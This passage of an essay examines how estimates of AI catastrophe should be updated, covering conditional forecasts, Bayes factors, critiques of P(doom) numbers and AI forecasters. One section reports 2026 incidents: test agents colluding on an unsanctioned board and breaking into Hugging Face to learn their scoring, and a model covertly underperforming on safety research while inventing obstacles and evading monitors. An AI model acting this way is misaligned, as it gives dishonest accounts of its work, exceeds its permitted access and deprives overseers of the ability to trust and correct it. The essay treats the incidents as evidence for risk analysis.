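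These scenarios concern what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it, and they cover many abilities at once. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a sign of rapid progress, but it doesn't by itself meet the panel's condition, which includes robots.

| Deadline | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid | Rapid compared with no assumption |
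|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 3.3 times |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 2.5 times |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2 times |

An expert who shared the median expert's probabilities of an AI catastrophe and learned that progress was rapid should double their estimate for 2100, from 5% to 10%. This raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:9, a Bayes factor of about 2.1.

The effect is larger for nearer deadlines. If AI advances slowly until 2030, little time remains for a disaster before the end of that year, but someone could still build a dangerous system in the seventy years before 2100. If no disaster happens by the end of 2030, the 10% estimate for 2100 will also have fallen slightly, to 9.1%.

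News that forecasters already expect can't move the estimate as much. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the panel's previous survey, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. By the limit on single events, learning that this will happen could raise a 5% estimate to at most 5%/0.80, or 6.25%. News about the speed of progress can move the estimate further because experts are less sure how fast progress will be.

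### Whether the panel's figures fit together

By the law of total probability, the 5% for 2100 should be an average of the probabilities under slow, moderate and rapid progress, weighted by how likely each scenario is. In the panel's first survey, the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. If m is the probability of catastrophe under moderate progress, then

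0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m = 5%

and m is about 4.4%. This lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid, as it should.

The fit is much tighter for the nearer deadlines. The same weights imply 1.2% by 2050 and 0.10% by 2030 under moderate progress, barely above the figures for slow progress. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow, the 2030 forecasts leave room for a probability of rapid progress of at most 24%. This matters for anyone who has since come to expect faster progress. An expert who accepts the panel's conditional forecasts but now thinks rapid progress is as likely as not should put the risk by 2030 at no less than

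0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 0.08% = 0.54%

which is nearly twice the panel's 0.3%. For 2100, the same change of mind would raise the estimate from 5% to about 6.8%, provided the other two scenarios keep their relative weights. Experts therefore shouldn't wait until 2030 and then double their estimates in one step. They should move a little each time the evidence makes rapid progress more likely.

The check has two weaknesses. First, medians need not obey the law of total probability, even if every expert's estimates do. Suppose three experts each think that slow and rapid progress are equally likely. Their probabilities of catastrophe are 2%, 0% and 20% under slow progress, and 2%, 10% and 20% under rapid progress, so their overall estimates are 2%, 5% and 20%. The medians are 2% for slow progress, 10% for rapid progress and 5% overall. But the average of 2% and 10% is 6%, so the published medians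 would look slightly wrong even though each expert is consistent.

The weights are the other weakness, because the 23% and 28% are forecasts of how panellists will vote in 2030, not probabilities of the scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked a different group for those probabilities directly. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid, while superforecasters gave 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. m is 6.0% with the economists' weights and 6.7% with the superforecasters'.

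Both results also lie between 2% and 10%, so the panel's figures pass the check with any of the three sets of weights. The check is weak because it can reveal only a large inconsistency, not which weights are right. Karger and colleagues used a stricter check on their own survey of economic forecasts. They compared each person's conditional answers with that person's overall answer and contacted people whose answers conflicted.

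### A smaller condition and an earlier answer

AIRO, the dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes, bases its conditional forecasts on a score that people can check within six months. Each model predicts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index half a year ahead, then estimates the risk if the score is higher or lower. The Forecasting Research Institute reported at the launch that the median prediction on 10 September 2026 for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model instead assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave AI a one-in-four chance of exceeding, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would take AIRO's 0.47% to about 0.67%.

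If good scores would raise the estimate, poor scores must lower it. If a score in the upper half of possible scores would typically multiply the estimate by 1.42, a score in the lower half must multiply it by 0.58 on average, which would reduce 0.47% to about 0.27%.

Two months after the forecast, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*. AIRO's models had thus forecast a rise of about seven points in six months, and five of those points came in the first two months. The forecast matched the existing trend, which Epoch AI had estimated in September at about 14 points a year. If that trend continues from 174, the top score in March will be about 179.

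A score of 174 doesn't justify multiplying the risk by 1.42, because it is still below the median prediction for March. But it makes a high score in March more likely, so the estimate should already have risen part of the way. If the probability of finishing in the upper half went from 50% to 80%, for example, the new estimate would be

0.80 × 0.67% + 0.20 × 0.27% = 0.59%

This change is much smaller than the panel's factor of 3.3 for the same deadline. The two are compatible because one half-year of fast progress is much weaker evidence than AI outperforming people at most work by 2030 would be.

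### What else a new model reveals

A higher capability score usually comes with other evidence about the risk. The release of a more capable model can make very powerful AI seem closer, which raises the estimated risk of catastrophe by any given date. Tests of the model also show how well its developers' alignment methods work, and its abilities may alarm governments into acting. Good test results and the prospect of government action can lower the estimate by more than the shorter timeline raises it.

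In the hard-or-easy example, the researcher gave a 20% credence to alignment being hard, with a 50% chance of catastrophe in that case and 1% otherwise, which makes 10.8% overall. Suppose those figures apply only if someone builds very powerful AI, and the researcher thinks there is a 60% chance of that by 2050. The risk of catastrophe by 2050 is then 0.60 × 10.8%, or 6.5%. Now suppose a new model raises the 60% to 80%. Suppose also that good behaviour in tests is half as probable if alignment is hard as if it is easy, that bad behaviour is twice as probable, and that new regulation lowers the chance of catastrophe in the hard case from 50% to 40%.

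| What the researcher learns | Very powerful AI by 2050 | Alignment is hard | Catastrophe if it is hard | Catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6.5% |
| The model is more capable | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8.6% |
| It also behaves well | 80% | 11% | 50% | 5.2% |
| It behaves well, and governments regulate | 80% | 11% | 40% | 4.3% |
| It behaves badly | 80% | 33% | 50% | 13.9% |
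| It behaves badly, and governments regulate | 80% | 33% | 40% | 11.2% |

The same jump in capability, with the same test scores, can therefore leave the researcher's estimate at either 4.3% or 13.9%.

Both optimists and pessimists on the expert panel told the Forecasting Research Institute that faster AI progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

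Some of those who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make state action unnecessary. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Because Anthropic had already released both models, the order didn't count as a restriction on a first release, but it was still a fast political response to capability. A forecaster who had already expected a response that strong had no reason to lower their estimate because of it.

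The median expert gave a 62% probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Any AI catastrophe would also meet this lower threshold, so learning that a disaster of at least this size will happen by 2050 could raise the 2% probability of a catastrophe by then to at most 2%/0.62, or 3.2%. A disaster by 2031 could raise it further, to at most roughly 13%, because the experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of one that early.

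The panel's figures show little sign that more capable AI would make other catastrophes less likely, though it might, for instance by speeding up vaccine design. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and of one from AI at 10%, which leaves about five percentage points for everything else. With slow progress, the typical expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is then 2%, the total is a little under 7%, which again leaves about five points.

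### Two incidents in 2026

Evidence about alignment often comes from incidents whose Bayes factors are hard to judge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

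To use the break-in as evidence, the researcher has to ask how probable it was if alignment is hard and how probable it was if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, agents will often pick up unintended aims and pursue them past the barriers meant to stop them. Hundreds of agents joining an attack on another company fits that well. But developers also make mistakes if alignment is easy, and fix them afterwards. Training that rewards high scores could easily produce agents that go looking for the scoring rules, and a test of hacking skill gives them the tools and the opportunity to break in. Suppose the break-in had a 40% probability if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. The factor is then 2, which raises the credence in "hard" from 20% to 33% and the probability of catastrophe in the original example from 10.8% to 17.3%.

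The size of the update depends on how the researcher describes what happened. With so many agents at work in 2026, *some* alarming incident was likely either way. If its probability was 95% in the hard case and 80% in the easy one, the factor is only 1.2 and the risk rises to 12.2%. Most of the evidence is in the details of the break-in, but the researcher has to include the reassuring ones, such as the fairly mundane motive, as well as the scale and coordination. They also have to consider the many unreported evaluations that passed without incident.

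OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a less visible failure. After staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research, and it did not disclose the difference. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap.

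Several details suggest that alignment is hard. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, the gap grew during training, and the company didn't find the exact cause. The earlier model had no gap, which could mean that the problem comes with greater ability. But the drop went together with ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The model may have learned tolerable values and a bad way of acting on them, which sounds easier to fix than a hidden goal of defeating its developers. The monitors' failure is more worrying, because it would matter whatever the model's motive was.

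If this report also deserves a factor of 2, the two incidents together give a factor of 4, which raises the credence in "hard" to 50% and the probability of catastrophe to 25.5%. But multiplying the factors is correct only if the incidents are independent once the difficulty of alignment is known. Both involved OpenAI's systems, so a single flaw in the company's training could have caused both. If the second incident deserves a factor of only 1.25 for someone who already knows about the first, the probability of catastrophe is 19.8%.

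Both incidents also matter for reasons beyond what they show about alignment. The successful attack, coordinated by hundreds of agents, is evidence about capability too. It led California to sue OpenAI in November, the Los Angeles Times reported, and legal pressure may make laboratories more careful. Covert underperformance could raise the danger directly, because laboratories now rely on models to help with safety research. If the fault extends to forecasting catastrophes, GPT-6 Astra's forecast for 2050 in AIRO, the highest of the four, also deserves less trust.

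### Finding the questions that matter

The factors of 2 above are guesses, which someone could adjust afterwards to suit their existing view. To prevent this, forecasters can say beforehand how much an event would change their estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looks for the events most worth asking about.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom were already worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions. After a quick first round of ratings, eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts studied a shortlist more carefully. For each question, they gave the probability of the event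 and their probability of extinction if it happened. A conditional tree links several such events in order, with a new probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

The superforecasters' initial estimates averaged 0.25% and the experts' about 17%. The table gives the average factor by which each event would multiply their estimates, with the event's average probability in brackets.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
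|---|---|---|
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 1.0 (53%) | 1.4 (60%) |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 2.5 (33%) | 1.2 (17%) |
| A leading laboratory's AI deceives people, by 2030 | 3.2 (32%) | 1.1 (66%) |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 2.4 (38%) | 1.4 (54%) |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel or similar, by 2030 | 13.4 (16%) | 1.9 (37%) |
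| No capable AI passes tests of alignment by 2070 | 0.8 (34%) | 1.5 (46%) |

The first row is the most relevant to jumps in capability. On average, these superforecasters said that AI as intelligent as people would not change their estimate of extinction at all. Actual misbehaviour would raise it much more. The experts would react less to deception, partly because they already expected it. They gave it a 66% chance, so seeing it happen could multiply their estimate of extinction by at most 1.5.

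These averages hide large differences between people. The 13.4 comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave that event a probability of 0.5% but would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% if it occurred. Across the questions for 2030, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ranged only from no change to a factor of 1.5.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. Their measure of uncertainty, known as entropy, is

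H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

The measure of uncertainty behaves much like p × (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability, but is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities. For the experts, learning whether a capable and apparently aligned AI exists by 2070 would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty about extinction, and learning whether AI matches human intelligence before 2040 would remove 4.2%.

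The same measure can be applied to the 2026 panel's forecasts. With the weights of 23%, 49% and 28%, learning whether progress by 2030 was rapid, moderate or slow would reduce the entropy of the 5% estimate for 2100 from 0.199 to an average of 0.190, or by about 4%. Rapid progress would double the estimate, but on average the experts would remain almost as unsure of the outcome as before. In the invented hard-or-easy example, learning how hard alignment is would reduce the entropy by 46%.

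Popular forecasting websites concentrate on the less informative kind of question. McCaslin and colleagues labelled these sites' AI questions by topic, and about 48% of the labels concerned faster progress, compared with 12% for alignment and 7% for harm caused by AI. In the superforecasters' ratings, questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the sites' most popular ones, though there were too few raters for the exact ratio to mean much.

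People also may not revise their estimates as they say they will. Many participants first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, and the researchers had to ask them to try again. Seven of the superforecasters later rated combinations of four events. By then, two of them had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the four events had happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that other news, or thinking through the combinations, may have caused the increases.

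The researchers proposed a follow-up after the questions for 2030 had resolved, to see whether participants' estimates had moved as far as they predicted. Part of that test may be possible already. The deception question is met if a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deceptive behaviour or something equivalent, and OpenAI's November report seems to qualify. The break-in less clearly meets the terms of the power-seeking question, which requires the developers to have tried to disable or destroy the system afterwards. Someone could now ask the eight superforecasters whether OpenAI's report has moved their estimates as far as each of them predicted in 2023 for such an event.

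## Can a number that cannot be checked be trusted?

A forecaster could say in advance how much each event would change their P(doom), update by exactly that amount every time, and still have started from a baseless number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the most thorough case against relying on these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind scholars or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments acting on them, because a state that limits people's freedom owes those people reasons they could accept. If the two announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, any official would ask for evidence before acting. They want officials to ask the same of someone who gives a 10% probability of AI catastrophe.

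### Past cases, theory and judgement

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer counts the accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat the difficulty as a matter of degree. For car accidents, a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For a country leaving the eurozone, a forecaster could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency, and each would give a different rate. For AI, *Forecasting AI overview* describes an attempt to build a class from historical catastrophes and extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no such class can show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and the risk depends mainly on those two questions.

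A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them because the same physics governs both. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. AI theorists have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is far less certain than the physics of impacts, and the calculation doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

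Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation rather than the models they had hoped for. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

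### Track records and rare events

People often trust a forecaster who has a good record but can't explain their method. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the error adds (q − p)² to the score on average. The error in a forecast of 1% for a one-in-a-million event therefore adds about 0.0001, the same as in a forecast of 51% for a fair coin, even though the 1% forecast is ten thousand times too high.

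Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does too, except when it is below 1%, when he reports 1%. This happens on about one question in a hundred and worsens his score on those questions by about 0.00003 on average, or about 0.0000003 per question overall. Luck affects scores much more than that, so an evaluator would need about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better, or about a hundred million with a stricter score based on logarithms. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is undetectable in practice.

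That goes too far, because an evaluator can choose to ask only about rare events. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the probability of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions can cast serious doubt on a forecaster's 1% estimates. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a similar complaint that if none of the rare events happens, nobody learns who was accurate. This is a real obstacle to distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion, which would take about three million questions about events that don't happen. But the dispute about AI is mostly between larger figures, and a forecaster's 3% estimates would be discredited if none of a hundred such events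 happened.

A forecaster's record on those questions would still have to carry over to AI catastrophe. A good record on elections would not be a reason to believe a forecaster who announced an alien landing. The same doubt applies when someone with a good record on coups and floods gives a probability of AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection stands on this point.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher numbers. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That is a defensible political view, but it doesn't show which way the estimates err.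 Karger mentions selection in both directions. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, while some of the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce those risks.

### What a percentage implies

The critics who responded to Hubinger's "more than 10%" in autumn 2026 were more concerned with what listeners would infer from it. Gold argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists who made forecasts about COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology to draw on. Hubinger had less than a decade of professional experience, in a field with no record of predicting extinctions. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

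Shendruk adds that the public has to trust the speaker's reputation because there are no data to inspect, and that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Combining estimates does help when people's errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel. It can't remove an error they all share, and people who have read the same few arguments about AI may well share an error.

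*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) starts with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about fundamentals. Tetlock's remedy was to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out in a later column that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the outcome is everyone's death. He also doubts that an accurate figure would be enough. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but gave little thought to what form the computers would take. Even a perfect forecast could have left it unprepared for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct P(doom) still wouldn't know whether to worry about a rogue system, a terrorist or a slow loss of control.

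These objections are stronger reasons to explain the number more fully than to withhold it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They cite this as evidence that numbers confuse people, since they would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. But without the 15%, nobody would have known what Khan meant by "optimist". Gold concedes that probabilities help people compare their beliefs and revise them.

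### Probabilities without frequencies

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-time events in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, even though the three probabilities are very different. Percentages give the experts a hundred ways to express such differences.

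Alexander also describes Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. When they say that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment, the number is useful because events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who guessed. If someone still refuses to call the number a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

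This argument rebuts the claim that a probability for a single event is meaningless, but it doesn't address the objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree with Alexander on the principle and say that their objection is empirical. Samotsvety's 17% is credible because the group has a good record on many questions whose answers are now known. Alexander asks readers to treat his own 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100 in the same way, but no comparable record supports it. He grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about rockets or elections.

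He also argues that someone who knew nothing about the question should say 50%. Most people find that absurd, which shows that they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But the 50% depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Someone who knew nothing and divided the future into extinction, permanent loss of control and neither would start with a two-thirds chance of disaster. And that knowledge about other technologies isn't enough to choose between 0.1% and 20%.

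### The number implied by a decision

Karger's main reply is that people who make decisions about AI rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. A legislature that holds hearings on extinction has already assumed the risk is large enough to discuss. Stating those forecasts as numbers lets people see where they disagree.

A calculation with invented costs shows how a decision implies a number. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $50 billion and would cut the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. Counting only these amounts, the restriction is worth its cost if

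p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $50 billion

which means that p is above 0.5%. A government that accepts these costs and rejects the restriction is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if its ministers think all such numbers are nonsense.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument has the same problem. They urge governments not to restrict AI development, partly because, they say, restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. Claiming that a policy would raise the risk means comparing two probabilities, and that comparison needs support as much as Hubinger's figure does.

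However, the implied number is no more accurate than a stated one, and it only shows which side of a threshold someone is on. Some decisions don't need it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Karger suggests checking whether a conclusion holds under both the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. The invented restriction fails Karger's check because the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is below the threshold and the AI experts' 3% is above it, so these estimates don't settle whether to adopt the restriction.

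### Scoring forecasts of smaller harms

Forecasters can be scored on disasters smaller than extinction. Harford explains that AIRO's models also forecast AI-caused losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about cybercrime losses and smaller disasters. The experts' answers imply roughly a 16% chance of such a disaster by 2031.

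Suppose another forecaster gives this event a 2% chance, compared with the experts' 16%, and a reader trusts both equally. If the event happens, the reader should multiply the odds in favour of the experts by 16/2, or 8, which raises confidence in them from 50% to 89%. If it doesn't happen, the factor is 84/98, and confidence in the experts falls only to 46%. A disaster would therefore be fairly strong evidence for the experts' forecast, but a few years without one would be very weak evidence against it.

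Even a long record of small harms might be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, because the two might arise through different processes. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths from AI are too few for a good trend line, and that any such line would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. A death caused by a chatbot's bad medical advice is weak evidence of whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers. Harms that resemble the feared catastrophe, such as damage by a system that evades attempts to shut it down, are a better test.

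Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones in AI progress, because such events are common enough to test forecasters' skill. But they warn that questions that are easy to score may not be very meaningful. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

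### How good are AI forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about real events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found superforecasters modestly ahead. By July 2026 several AI systems had matched them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar websites, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

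Other contests had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems.

The human side of the ForecastBench comparison is out of date, because the superforecasters last answered in 2024 and the institute extrapolates from those answers. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although their method depends on discussion and updating. It also questions whether the AI systems make their own forecasts or mostly copy the market. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices supplied in the test. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 entrants, including the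 superforecasters' median, and found that none clearly beat those prices. Matching the superforecasters on such questions therefore means doing about as well as a good market price. AI catastrophe has no good market price to match, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

Alexander (November 2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He says the open question is how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. AIRO's estimates of how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress are conditional forecasts, so they rely on a skill that researchers are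 still working out how to measure.

Causal questions are harder still. Governments might sign a strict treaty on AI only after a terrifying accident. A forecaster could then correctly say that catastrophe is more likely if there is a treaty, even though the treaty itself reduces the risk. To study this, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. AI progress is also hard to forecast. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it did in September.

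In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July, Alexander wrote that there is less evidence about how AI forecasters handle long-term, society-wide and "truly weird" events. He had asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside their competence. He admitted that this looked bad coming from someone urging others to trust AI forecasters.

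Forecasting skill may not carry over even between neighbouring subjects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions about the years up to 2026 and finds that the technical ones held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. ForecastBench provides good evidence that AIRO's models can gather news and weigh it sensibly, but very little that their 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearer the truth than 2% or 40%.

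### Two people at 10%

Alexander illustrates how the same probability can come from very different amounts of knowledge. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and for an unfamiliar process whose two results someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and needn't also describe how much the speaker knows, since people can ask about that separately.

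New evidence moves some credences much more than others. A credence is resilient, in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's term, if the evidence likely to arrive would move it only a little. Another philosopher, James Joyce, connected resilience with how much evidence a person has.

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and both think a method of supervising AI has an 80% chance of working. Ana thinks the risk depends almost entirely on the method, so her probability of catastrophe is 1% if it works and 46% if it fails. Ben's is 9% if it works and 14% if it fails. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely if the method fails as if it works. Both now think the method has a 50% chance of failing, which raises Ana's probability of catastrophe to 23.5% and Ben's to only 11.5%.

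Ben's estimate is more resilient against this evidence, but an election might move him much further than Ana if his 10% depends on what governments do. Resilience can also come from stubbornness, since someone who ignores all evidence will never change their estimate. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study had an estimate that was stable against the news they expected but not against news they thought very unlikely. Karger says that they gave only about a 1% chance to a finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, but that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

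### Belief as a range

Some philosophers and risk analysts think that a person with very little evidence shouldn't state a single probability. They represent the person's belief by a range, known as an imprecise probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains a version of this with a six-sided die that has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides have a star, so the evidence supports a range from 17% to 67%. A person who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones can say 33%, but readers can't tell from that figure alone that it depends on an assumption.

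Lohn sorts an expert's evidence into the share that supports catastrophe, the share that opposes it and the share that is ignorance. A probability of 25% could come from strong evidence, with 25% in favour and 75% against. It could also come from 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, because the ratio is the same. A table of P(doom)s would show 25% for both forecasters, but new evidence would affect them differently. If an independent piece of evidence against catastrophe arrived with a weight of 1%, the well-supported 25% would fall to 24.8% and the other to about 7%, by a standard rule for combining evidence that Lohn describes.

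Ranges can be updated too. In Lohn's example, an expert has evidence with a weight of 15% for catastrophe and none against, so their range runs from 15% to 100%. An independent expert has 20% in favour and again none against. The combined lower end is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32

and the range becomes 32% to 100%. The top doesn't move, and no number of further experts will lower it until one of them offers evidence against catastrophe. Ten independent experts like the first would raise the bottom to 80%. If they had all read the same papers, that would count the same evidence ten times, and Lohn recommends a different rule for such cases, closer to an average.

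Very wide ranges have a similar problem when people apply Bayes' rule to every credence in them. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 widens a range of 1% to 50% to about 3% to 75%. A range from 0% to 100% never changes, because no evidence can move a credence of exactly 0% or 100%. Excluding the two end points doesn't help, since any given evidence will leave a credence close enough to 100% almost unchanged. Someone who starts with the full range to avoid assuming anything therefore can't learn from evidence. They have to start with a narrower range, and choosing its ends takes the same kind of unsupported judgement that critics dislike in a single number. Lohn accepts that policymakers should be as sceptical of these figures as of ordinary probabilities, and recommends them mainly because they make ignorance visible.

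### What to publish beside the headline

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind a number, and Lohn wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. A published estimate also needs enough detail for readers to tell later whether it has changed and why. The table gives an invented example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the estimate | 1 December 2026 |
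| Outcome | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Deadline | End of 2100 |
| Assumptions | Governments respond to AI about as firmly as they have since 2023 |
| Estimate and range | 10%, with anything from 3% to 25% seeming reasonable |
| What would change it | 20% if a laboratory loses control of a model for a month before 2031 (probability 20%); 7.5% if none does |

The assumptions matter because people react to danger. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but the engineers would still need to deflect it. Likewise, if a low P(doom) estimate depends on a vigorous response, it isn't evidence that the response is unnecessary.

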